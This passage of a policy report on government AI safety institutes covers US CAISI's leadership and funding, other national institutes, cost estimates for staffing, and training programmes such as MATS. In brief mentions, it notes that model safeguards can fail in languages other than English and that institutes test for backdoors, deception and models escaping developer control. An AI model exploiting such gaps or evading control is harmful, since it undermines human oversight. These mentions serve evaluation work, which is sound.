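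Automation and partnerships let a small team do much more than it otherwise could. But the partners' experts were already working in the field, and CAISI still needed enough of its own staff to choose the tests and judge the results. NIST seems to have known this, because it asked the advisers how it could accelerate the "recruitment of talented AI researchers".

### The American centre in 2026

The centre then went through three heads in a few months. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, had previously run the Energy Department's Office of Science. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months, although an official indicated that the appointment had always been interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the Commerce Department expected to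 name a permanent head within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Meanwhile, part of the centre's work moved elsewhere. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had placed new restrictions on CAISI, including an order to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models.

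There is a sensible argument for giving this work to the NSA, which already employs many cyber specialists with security clearances. A civilian centre might need years to recruit the same people. In a letter to the White House on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd accepted the NSA's expertise but asked that CAISI be allowed to continue its work and publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings benefit future researchers and help companies and outside groups evaluate models. Publication matters for the workforce because people who will never work at the centre can learn from its methods. Researchers also build careers on published work, so a ban on publishing would probably make the centre less attractive to them.

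The centre has continued to publish some of its work, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the centre must have completed it after the reported order. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. NIST is also accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance about measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves what people can do.

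Public reports on how safely particular AI systems perform are lacking, and members of Congress were asking about them by August. Guidance on good practice is useful, but readers can't learn from it whether a specific model is dangerous. Few outsiders could produce such reports, because most lack the centre's access to the models and its permission to attack them.

By October the centre had its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The centre's budget is about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more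 prominence and perhaps more money. Its role may change again soon. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that a new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

The evidence that a directorate is a better form than a centre inside an agency is fairly weak. The executive branch controls both institutes and has renamed both, and both depend on companies for access to models. AISI is also close to its head of government, but it still publishes alarming results about the models it tests. It has had much more money and steadier political support, and either could explain more of the difference between the institutes than their organisational form does.

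The way the US set up its institute does explain some of the damage, though. Probation rules put almost the whole staff at risk at once, and the president could give a central task to other agencies because no law assigned it to CAISI. The bills in Congress that would write the centre into law might have helped with the second problem, but they would not have given it a director.

### Institutes that rely on other organisations' researchers

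South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. The institute's first head, Kim Myung-joo, was a university professor. ETRI already had engineers, computers and a payroll, and its researchers are not ordinary civil servants, so the institute could assemble a team quickly. But ETRI's main job is developing technology, and each engineer who transfers to the safety institute leaves one fewer for the rest of the laboratory. Unless ETRI hires a replacement, the transfer gives South Korea another safety worker without increasing its total number of engineers. That may well be worthwhile, since many other employers develop products.

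In 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The government had set up the centre two years earlier with S$50 million. Students can learn evaluation there by working on real projects, and senior researchers can join without giving up teaching. Of all these forms, a university centre is probably the best suited to adding people to the field. But it is removed from decision-making and has no authority over companies, so Singapore still needs officials elsewhere who understand its results.

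Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on cybersecurity. Much of the institute's early work was bringing ministries together and writing guides, including one on red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Its first executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from an insurance company. A small coordinating office can spare ten ministries from each inventing its own tests, but it could hardly build something like "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, because that takes full-time engineers months.

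In November 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute. Part of the research goes through CIFAR, a research organisation that already ran a national AI programme. CIFAR funds projects that academics propose, while scientists at the National Research Council work on the government's own priorities. Funding academics suits a country with famous AI research groups, because professors who would never apply for a government job can still contribute and supervise younger researchers. Hiring managers told MATS Research that the field's greatest shortage is of supervisors. But a government that depends on academic grants would struggle to act as quickly as Britain, where ministers wrote to businesses about Claude Mythos Preview eight days after its announcement.

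India's institute, announced in January 2025, is a hub with universities and other institutions as its "spokes". This design can reach many researchers in a large country at low cost. It is also the design that could most easily exist mainly on paper, since an institution can join without hiring anyone. India's earlier projects on safe and trusted AI covered worthwhile subjects such as deepfake detection and bias in algorithms, but somebody who has spent two years detecting deepfakes can't necessarily test whether a model will escape its developer's control. The number of partners is therefore a poor measure of how many people could do that work.

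Australia announced its institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding and a planned start in early 2026. The institute is part of the industry ministry, as Britain's AISI is part of the science ministry. Its role is to monitor and test AI and to advise existing regulators, which keep their enforcement powers. Because Australia began two years after Britain, it could study the British experience first, but it was also hiring when AISI and AI companies already employed many of the experienced people.

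### What the international network can share

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that governments have set up organisations like AISI in ten other countries, often with British help. They cite the 2024 agreement to launch an international network of safety institutes, but that agreement doesn't reliably show how many working institutes exist. Australia, for example, was a founding member in November 2024, a year before it announced its own institute.

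The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST reports that the network has published a list of key practices and open questions on measuring AI. Shared methods help new institutes avoid repeating others' mistakes and make results from different countries easier to compare.

Members have also tested models together. In one exercise, published in 2025, they checked whether models' safeguards worked equally well in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. Developers do much of their safety testing in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The exercise needed people who could read the answers and judge whether they were harmful in context, which is a subtler task than translation. A small country can provide such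 people even if it has no supercomputer or AI company.

But the network depends on its members' staff. A country can learn a lot from a joint exercise if it has three evaluators, but with none it can only read the report. Membership doesn't guarantee access to models either. The White House asked companies to hold back models from AISI even though Britain and the United States were both founding members.

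### Does a country without frontier companies need its own institute?

Starting an institute costs less now than it did in 2023. Inspect is free, and a new team can copy methods that AISI and others have published. It can also test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without any company's permission. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A small institute could therefore study abilities close to the frontier, although it couldn't warn its government about a closed model before release.

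The case against this is that much of the work would be duplicated. If AISI has already tested GLM-5.2, a second government learns little by running the same tests and has to compete for the same scarce evaluators. A small institute is more useful when it does what AISI won't do for it, such as testing models in the national language or on a copy of the software that runs the country's hospitals. It can do this, and explain foreign results to ministers, with fewer than 200 staff.

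The main alternative to a safety institute is funding universities. Under the Biden administration, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a centre on testing and evaluating AI. Such grants pay for research and can train students, so over several years they should add more people to the workforce than an institute that hires existing experts. They also need no new public body, and a change of government is less likely to disrupt them.

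If there are no safety jobs at home when the students graduate, the best ones will probably leave for London or San Francisco. Many South Korean AI specialists already go abroad. The world still gains a safety researcher, but the government that paid for the training has no one it can rely on for help when a new model comes out. A professor with a grant can give advice, but may be busy, may lack a security clearance, and has no obligation to help.

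An institute can also weaken universities. In a country with five senior researchers in the field, hiring three of them full-time would leave two to train everybody else. Joint appointments would reduce this problem, which is one reason for a small country to prefer Singapore's form to Britain's.

A small permanent team at a university or public laboratory seems the best choice for most such countries, provided it has a direct line to ministers and enough money to fund outside research. No one has yet shown this by comparing results, and the institutes are too young for a fair comparison. The choice also depends on whether American companies keep sharing models with AISI and AISI shares its findings. If they do, a small country can rely on Britain for most frontier testing. If interruptions like the 17-day one in 2026 become common, several countries might do better to fund a joint institute,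 which could afford its own serious testing of open-weight models and would have more bargaining power with the companies than any member alone.

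## Estimating how many staff an institute needs and what they cost

The most detailed public estimate of how big a permanent team should be is for CAISI, the American institute. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants CAISI to have more money, estimated that employing enough people to do everything the Trump administration had asked of CAISI would cost up to $84 million a year. CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September.

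### From a list of tasks to a budget

IFP took the centre's tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's June 2025 announcement and sorted them into four areas of work. To decide how many people each area needed, it talked to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at places such as AISI. The headcounts are informed guesses, because there is no formula for calculating how many engineers a task such as checking foreign models for hidden backdoors needs.

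The price of a post is easier to pin down. IFP used a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplied this by 1.8, because NIST spends about $1.78 on its internal operations for every dollar of salary. That gives $351,360, or roughly $350,000 per post. If all the money in the four areas goes on staff, dividing by $350,000 shows how many people IFP had in mind:

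| Area of work | Cost per year | Posts at $350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | about 149 |

The centre also needs leaders, operations staff and people to brief officials. IFP assumed one such employee for every six to ten technical staff, which would add 15 to 25 posts and bring the wage bill to between $57 million and $61 million. It added 10% for other overhead, then added 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing. These additions bring the full budget to about 1.3 times the wage bill (1.1 × 1.18).

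This gives $74 million to $79 million, which is $5 million to $10 million less than IFP's $84 million. IFP's total implies a wage bill of about $65 million, or 185 posts. The full model must therefore include either about 36 support staff and leaders, one for every four people in the work areas, or some other cost. The gap is too small to change the argument, but it suggests that the $84 million figure is only approximate.

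With the additions included, each post costs about $455,000. IFP's cheaper version of the centre would cost $26 million and have about 57 staff. They could run the core tests on new American and foreign models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and set some basic standards, but would have little time for industry or international partners. The full version would test more models more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies and help set up a centre where banks and utilities could report AI-enabled attacks.

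Some of the 185 staff would do work other than AI safety, such as studying how other countries are adopting AI or representing American interests on standards committees. The 109 posts for developing and running tests are the closest to a count of safety workers, though they also include some analysis of international competition.

### How well the estimate holds up

The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 supports IFP's figure for the cost per post. It sought an extra $16.053 million for CAISI and 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing in July. That is about $472,000 per post, within 4% of IFP's figure. Some of the 34 might work elsewhere in NIST, so the match could be partly coincidence.

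AISI provides a rougher check. ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million allocation is about an eighth of AISI's budget, which would give AISI around $80 million a year. With about 200 staff, that is about $400,000 per person, including computing and research grants. IFP's full centre, with 185 staff, would be about the same size and cost slightly more. But IFP used AISI's staffing to check its own numbers, so the similarity doesn't prove that 185 is the right number.

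IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if its institute got the same share of total government spending as AISI does in Britain. Current figures put it at only about $320 million. US federal spending is around $7 trillion a year, about four times British public spending of around £1.3 trillion ($1.7 trillion), and AISI's budget is $80 million. For IFP's figure to be right, AISI would need a budget of over $200 million. IFP may have used a multi-year sum for AISI or a narrower definition of British spending.

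The absolute cost of a working institute, about $80 million, is a better guide than its share of a national budget, even using the corrected figure. A simulated corporate network costs about as much to build in Maryland as in London, and a larger country doesn't need four times as many. IFP also compares the centre's cost to the price of one F-35 fighter jet, $84 million. That comparison shows that the United States can afford the centre, but not how many people the centre needs.

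Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too high. The 1.8 multiplier already covers NIST's running costs, so the extra 10% for overhead may count some of them twice. Without it, the total would fall to about $76 million. IFP also says that assuming the same salary for everyone overstates pay for operations and administrative staff. But it understates pay for senior researchers, so a team that needs many of them could easily cost more than estimated.

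A more serious problem affects the largest item, the 70 posts for developing tests and standards. IFP expects that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", so engineers can build them first and then switch to running them. AISI's experience with the Zero Energy test was very different, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run. If tests in other fields become outdated as quickly, the engineers can't switch, and the centre will need some people to build new tests while others run the existing ones.

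The task list is also out of date, because President Trump's June 2026 order assigned other agencies to measure models' cyber abilities. If those agencies do the work, CAISI needs fewer cyber specialists than IFP assumed, but the government as a whole does not need fewer.

### What Congress has provided

Congress's agreement for fiscal 2026 gave NIST at least $55 million for AI, of which up to $10 million was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The rest of the centre's $15 million that year came from a government modernisation fund, which had lent it $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless something replaces that loan, the centre will have a third less money in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2026.

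At $455,000 per post, the sums under discussion would pay for very different institutes:

| Source of the figure | Per year | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 22 |
| The same, plus half of the loan | $15 million | 33 |
| Obernolte's bill, as approved in committee | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's limited centre | $26 million | 57 |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
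| IFP's full centre | $84 million | 185 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 220 |

The request is for $27 million, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation to NIST's advisers, puts the new total at $28 million. The $17 million increase for AI includes $0.947 million to adjust the existing budget, and the presentation's starting figure of $11 million seems to include that adjustment already. Counting it only once gives $27 million.

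The administration wanted this increase while cutting NIST's total budget from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects requested by individual members of Congress. IFP suggests paying for a larger CAISI with money from NIST's other laboratories. But those laboratories would be shrinking too, and some of them employ the computer scientists and measurement experts CAISI needs to work with. Moving both the money and the people would enlarge CAISI without adding to NIST's expertise.

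Representative Jay Obernolte has asked for the most money. His bill to put the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the one-year sum in Lieu's bill. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. While that cap remains, the centre might not be able to use extra money to hire more of them.

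Obernolte's $100 million is not much more than IFP's $84 million, but it comes without a published list of tasks and posts. The administration has been even less specific. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Congress had not settled on any of these figures by 5 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its Commerce Department spending bill on 12 November. The House version would give NIST's research programmes $725 million excluding community projects, $119 million less than in fiscal 2026 (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce Justice Science and Related Agencies Summary*). The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the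 Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

Stopgap laws generally continue the previous year's funding, and the centre's allocation was still $10 million in November. This makes hiring hard even if Congress eventually approves the full request, because a manager who knows the budget only until the stopgap expires can't responsibly offer 34 people permanent jobs.

IFP lists some ways to support CAISI without new funding from Congress, but most suit equipment better than staff. A Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses could buy computers or pay for a test range, but salaries recur every year. Other agencies could lend people to CAISI, but this would not increase the government's total workforce. IFP's proposal for a non-profit NIST Foundation is more promising for the workforce because the foundation could raise private money for large fellowship programmes, though creating it would require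 a law.

### Staffing targets for the AI Office

The EU's AI Office needs investigators and lawyers as well as evaluators, because since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, commission evaluations, order changes and propose fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030. Other advocates have asked for 200 specialists.

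At IFP's US cost per person, 160 people would cost about $73 million a year and 200 about $91 million, though European salaries would probably make the real figures lower. Either target would put the Office in the same range as AISI and IFP's full CAISI, between 160 and 220 people. This agreement is weaker evidence for that size than it seems, because AISI was the first large institute and anyone planning another naturally uses it as a model.

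The Office's workload also depends on choices that nobody could have known when proposing a target. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice can expect fewer information requests than those that haven't, so each new signatory saves the Office some work. A problem that a cooperative company may settle through talks could occupy a team of lawyers for years if the company is hostile. Christoph also points out that the amendments proposed in November 2025 would give the Office more to supervise, including AI products that a developer builds on its own model.

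A 2030 staffing target is late, because the Office's powers began in 2026. In the years between, companies will learn whether the Office can follow up a request for documents with a competent test.

### Do AI agents reduce the number of staff needed?

IFP's model includes very little money for AI use. Its 8% for computing is about $31,000 per post per year, which has to cover both running the tests and any AI agents that help the staff.

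AI companies spend far more. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, which is nearly 20 times IFP's allowance and much more than IFP's model assumes it costs to employ a researcher.

A public institute might not need as much as OpenAI's figure of $600,000 per person. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its researchers can use them more wastefully than a government office could. Companies may also let an institute test their models for free. But even a tenth of OpenAI's figure, $60,000 per person, would be about double what IFP set aside.

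If a government matched OpenAI's median and had to pay list prices, each post would cost about $1.03 million, so $84 million would pay for 82 people rather than the 185 in IFP's model. The smaller team would get more done only if agents made each person at least 2.3 times as productive.

Agents might well manage this for some of the work. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, and 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Running tests is probably closer to monitoring training runs. IFP describes evaluators going through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem, and an agent can do a first reading much faster. CAISI has already automated parts of its testing. Agents are therefore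 most likely to reduce the need for the 39 posts for monitoring and running tests.

The case is weaker for the people who decide what to test and what the results mean. An agent that completes 46% of its tasks fails at the rest, and somebody has to identify the failures. The best agents also come from the companies whose models the institute is testing. A government that relied on a company's model to grade that same model, or its successor, would lose much of the independence it wanted from having its own experts. Some tests involve secret information about weapons, which staff can't simply send to a commercial service.

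Cheaper testing can also lead institutes to test more. Claude Mythos Preview's scores were still rising when it ran out of tokens, so an institute that wants to find the most a model can do has to pay for longer runs. Tests also have to get longer as agents become able to work for days. An institute could therefore need a larger computing budget every year even if its staff stayed the same size.

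Agents will therefore probably shift part of the cost from salaries to computing, and cut junior posts more than senior ones. That would make hiring harder in one way, because senior people are in shortest supply. It would also remove some of the jobs in which juniors learn. But an institute can buy computing in days, while filling a post may take months. If the people aren't available, spending more on AI for the existing team is sensible, and 8% looks much too low.

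### Whether there are people to hire

A cost model assumes that suitable people will take each job at the stated salary. IFP says its salary is too low for senior researchers and team leaders, who would need special pay arrangements. It doesn't estimate how many qualified people would accept either level of pay, or how long it would take to find them.

IFP's four work areas and Pour Demain's target for the AI Office add up to 309 people, about half the number of technical safety workers in the September 2025 count. Some of the 309 could be lawyers, standards experts or ordinary software engineers, and the field has surely grown since that count. But if both institutes tried to fill these posts within a year or two, they would mostly recruit from each other, from AISI and from the non-profits that train newcomers.

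CAISI was apparently already having some trouble finding people when it had $15 million, since NIST was asking its advisers for help with recruitment. A budget of $27 million seems easier to use well, because a recruitment drive could plausibly fill the 34 extra posts. Going straight to $84 million would mean finding about 150 more people than the earlier budget could support, while also replacing those who leave.

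This is a reason to increase the budget in stages and put more of the early money into grants. IFP's full model includes about $7 million a year for contracts and grants. Spending that money on university teams could train some of the people the centre would want to hire three or four years later. The same amount would cover salaries for about 20 posts, but those posts may stay empty.

The model also cannot show what the last 50 people would achieve, because it only counts tasks and prices them. A centre with 130 staff might catch nearly everything that one with 185 would, or it might miss the most important danger because it had no biologist. Congress could learn more from CAISI's recent recruitment than from another cost estimate: how many qualified people applied, how many turned down an offer, and how long each post stayed vacant.

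## Training new AI safety researchers

A government that can't find enough people for its AI safety jobs can pay to train more. The main training routes differ in length and in how much time each trainee needs from an experienced researcher.

| Route | Usual length | What the trainee does | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | About 8 weeks | Learns the main risks and research methods | Teachers |
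| Research fellowship | 10 to 13 weeks, often with an extension of 6 to 12 months | Carries out one project with a mentor | Good mentors, and jobs afterwards |
| Doctorate | 4 years | Takes courses, then does original research | Funded places and supervisors |
| Retraining for experienced people | 6 weeks to 6 months | Applies existing skills to a safety problem | Few places, and the salary people give up |

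Introductory courses are the easiest to expand, because the teacher doesn't have to be a leading researcher. *Lisbon AI Safety Hub Foundations of AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (Mercy, 2026) describes an eight-week course for students and working professionals. Such a course can help people decide whether to go further, but it won't teach them to build a test like "The Last Ones".

Most people first do safety research in a fellowship. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 for 13 weeks (Kamuri, *LASR Labs Winter 2027 AI Safety Research Programme*, 2026), and the ERA fellowship in Cambridge pays £10,000 for ten weeks (Saeed, *Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship Winter 2027*, 2026). There are similar programmes for policy research. In GovAI's 2026 winter fellowship, fellows each completed a supervised project on AI governance between January and April (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). More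 information has been published about MATS than about any other programme, and MATS says it has trained 631 people since late 2021.

### How MATS selects and trains people

Applicants for the winter 2027 MATS programme began with a general application, which included a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two references. Those applying to do experiments on AI models then took one or two standardised tests of research judgement and technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours. Applicants who passed chose "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors interviewed candidates and often set them further work, some of it lengthy. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), sets a task that takes about 12 hours. Mentors then ranked the candidates, candidates submitted their own rankings, and MATS used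 both to match them.

MATS says it selects 4% to 7% of applicants. In summer 2022 it took a third. An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions gives about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026, or 5.5%, which is within the official range. MATS's *Summer 2026* confirms the 120 fellows and lists 100 mentors, but the number of applicants comes only from the unsigned analysis.

MATS fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, most of them in Berkeley and the rest in London. In Anthropic's stream, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has a project and a main mentor, who makes the important decisions with them. Fellows can expect at least one hour a week with a mentor, plus messages in between. A MATS research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help when a project stalls.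 Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end.

For its next programme, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 computing budget, as well as free housing, food and travel. In summer 2026 the stipend was larger than the computing budget, at $15,000 compared with $12,000, according to MATS. The new amounts total $43,200 per fellow, or $5.2 million for a cohort of 120, before housing, food and staff. For the assumed cost of one CAISI post in IFP's model, a government could pay the stipends and computing budgets of ten fellows.

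Most MATS fellows train for 9 to 15 months rather than three, because about three-quarters of them continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for around 60% of all the time people spend in the programme. Fellows who took the extension in 2024 generally told MATS that after ten weeks they had only just started to build momentum and were far from having publishable results. A ministry that copied only the first three months would get the cheaper but less productive part of the programme.

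### Mentors and the jobs that follow

According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor in its 2025 summer programme, and 57 mentors took part with 98 fellows. A year later there were 100 mentors, and the number of fellows per mentor had fallen from 1.7 to 1.2. Willing mentors are apparently not that scarce, but good ones are harder to find. In a 2024 survey of its alumni, MATS found that the less useful mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

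The minimum commitment is one hour a week with each fellow. For 120 fellows over 12 weeks, that is 1,440 hours, less than one person's working year. Many mentors give more. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, two or three hours a week is common, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Even at three hours a week per fellow, the whole cohort would need only about two and a half working years of mentoring.

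Supervising the same people once they have jobs takes much more time, because it goes on for years and the supervisor is responsible for the results. This may explain why hiring managers complain about a shortage of supervisors while MATS keeps expanding. According to MATS, it moved to three programmes a year in 2026. If all three were as large as the summer one, MATS alone would train 360 people a year, in a field where the September 2025 count found only about 600 technical safety workers worldwide.

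In the 2024 survey, some alumni already seemed to be having trouble finding work. Of those who replied, 39% said job recommendations would help them, and one had been applying for safety jobs "for years now". Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, thinks a lack of founders, field-builders and grantmakers limits the field's growth. This is compatible with a shortage of supervisors, because founders can create jobs but still need senior people to run the teams.

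Hiring managers interviewed in late 2025 by MATS, a training programme, expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. They also found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools, because juniors often don't notice when the code is bad. If they are right, training programmes have to produce people with good judgement about which experiments are worth running. MATS's twelve weeks is a short time to learn that, and some critics in the field complain that it increasingly selects people for how quickly they can carry out experiments.

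A government that wants to expand training should pay for supervisors as well as trainees. Funding a senior researcher's post at a university or safety institute, on the condition that they supervise four junior researchers, would create the places that fellows currently compete for. This would take longer to show results than announcing 100 new fellowships, but more of the fellows would probably still be in the field three years later.

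### What the alumni figures prove

The 2024 survey covered people who had finished one of the first four programmes, up to summer 2023. Only 72 of these alumni (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were doing safety work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers.

The survey had a 46% response rate, and 78% of respondents did safety work. If nobody who ignored the survey did safety work, the true share would be about 36% (0.46 × 0.78). If all of them did, it would be about 90%. The survey can't narrow that range, but people who have left a field are probably less keen to answer questions about it, which would put the true share below 78%. The share with a safety job or internship could be as low as 23%.

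MATS now says that 75% of people who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but it doesn't explain how it counted them. It also says it had trained 446 people by late 2025, so 75% would be about 335, or nearly a third of the safety workers in the September 2025 count. The two figures may be based on different definitions of the field, and the September count was probably too low, but even if only half as many MATS graduates work in the field, MATS would be one of the main ways into the profession.

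We can't tell from this how many alumni would have become safety researchers without MATS. The programme selects people who are committed to the subject and have produced some work in it. Some were already doing PhDs and returned to them afterwards. If a programme admits the 5% of applicants who seem most likely to succeed in a field, many of them will succeed even if it teaches them nothing.

When MATS surveyed its fellows, 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. People are also not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise, particularly when they are grateful to the programme, and fellows rate it 9.4 out of 10 on average.

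A better study would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. Mentors already rank their candidates, so MATS could follow the last person who got an offer in each stream and the first who didn't, and compare what they were doing three years later. The study would have to account for rejected applicants who reapply and join a later cohort. Choosing by lottery among candidates a mentor rates equally would provide even more convincing evidence. Any government that pays for a fellowship could require one of these studies as a condition of funding.

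Even that would measure only what happened to individuals. Suppose the fellowship helps Alice get a job at a safety institute that Bob would otherwise have got, and Bob goes back to designing websites. The fellowship has changed Alice's career without adding to the number of safety researchers, and the institute gains only to the extent that Alice is better than Bob.

New organisations are stronger evidence that the field has grown, because they create jobs. Around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme, because the founders got to know each other's work there. This is one person's testimony, chosen by MATS for its own website, but it describes a plausible way that a fellowship could create jobs as well as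 fill them.

### Retraining engineers and officials

The field lacks senior people, and experienced professionals are an obvious group to recruit. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists several programmes for them, including a paid residency at Anthropic of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. It also lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, which helps technical people move into policy.

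An engineer with ten years' experience on large software systems already has some of the skills that hiring managers say junior candidates lack, such as navigating other people's code and working across teams. They may still need to learn how to choose a research question. Moving into safety research can also slow their growth as engineers. One former machine-learning engineer told MATS that they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

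Money is a bigger obstacle for experienced engineers than for students. The current MATS stipend works out at $1,600 a week, or about $83,000 a year, which is less than half the salary IFP assumed for a CAISI post. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend, but the survey covers only people who came, and somebody with children and a mortgage may never have applied. If governments want experienced engineers, it probably makes more sense to hire them at a normal salary and train them on the job than to offer them a fellowship.

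The best-known example for officials is Peter Wallich's course on frontier models, which more than 400 British civil servants have taken. Wallich told GovInsider that demand was high, but the article doesn't include the cost or what participants learned. AISI could check what they learned fairly easily by giving officials the Mythos Preview result before and after the course and asking them what a hospital should do about it.

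Courses for officials can grow much faster than fellowships because one teacher can teach a whole class, but the courses don't produce more safety researchers.

### Doctorates, and what governments fund

Britain's main publicly funded training scheme with "safe AI" in its title is a doctoral centre at the University of York. It plans to take 60 students over five years, about 12 a year, and the first group started in September 2024. According to the university's *SAINTS CDT* page, students spend much of the first six months on courses and team projects, then move towards their own research over the rest of the four-year degree. Partner organisations in industry and the public sector host them for "research exchanges". The centre pays their fees and a tax-free stipend, which was at least £19,237 a year in 2025.

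York's centre was one of 12 AI doctoral centres that shared £117 million, according to the University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023). An equal share would be £9.75 million, or about £162,500 per student. That is roughly five times the current stipend and computing budget for a MATS fellow, but it covers four years, so the doctorate costs about £3,400 per month, compared with £11,000 for the MATS fellow.

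No students have graduated yet, and those who take the full four years will finish from autumn 2028. There is therefore no data yet on the outcomes that matter, such as how many graduates go into safety work and who employs them. If recruitment has gone to plan, about 36 people are now in training.

Not all of the 60 students will be able to test a frontier model. The centre takes students from law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences as well as computer science, and its research is mostly about AI in autonomous systems. One partner is NATS, the British air traffic control company (University of York, *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*). The suggested reading includes well-known papers on preventing AI from pursuing the wrong goals, as well as work on treating sepsis and on who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. These are real safety problems, and the national authorities that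 enforce the EU's AI Act would welcome graduates who have studied them. But a graduate who can certify an air traffic control system would still have to learn a lot before joining AISI's cyber team.

Canada's grants to academics, Singapore's university-based institute and South Korea's general support for AI specialists can all help to train safety researchers, though often as a by-product. The Alignment Project, which Canada's institute helps to fund, offers up to £1 million per project, and part of a grant that size could pay for a doctoral student or two. To learn how many evaluators they have gained, these governments would need to track how many people each project trained and where those people went, because counts of grants or AI graduates don't measure this.

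### Is a doctorate too slow?

The British government announced York's funding in October 2023. The first of the 60 students should graduate nearly five years later, and the last won't finish until 2032. New models have become too capable for AISI's cyber tests so quickly that a student who chose such a test as a thesis topic in 2024 would probably have had to start again several times.

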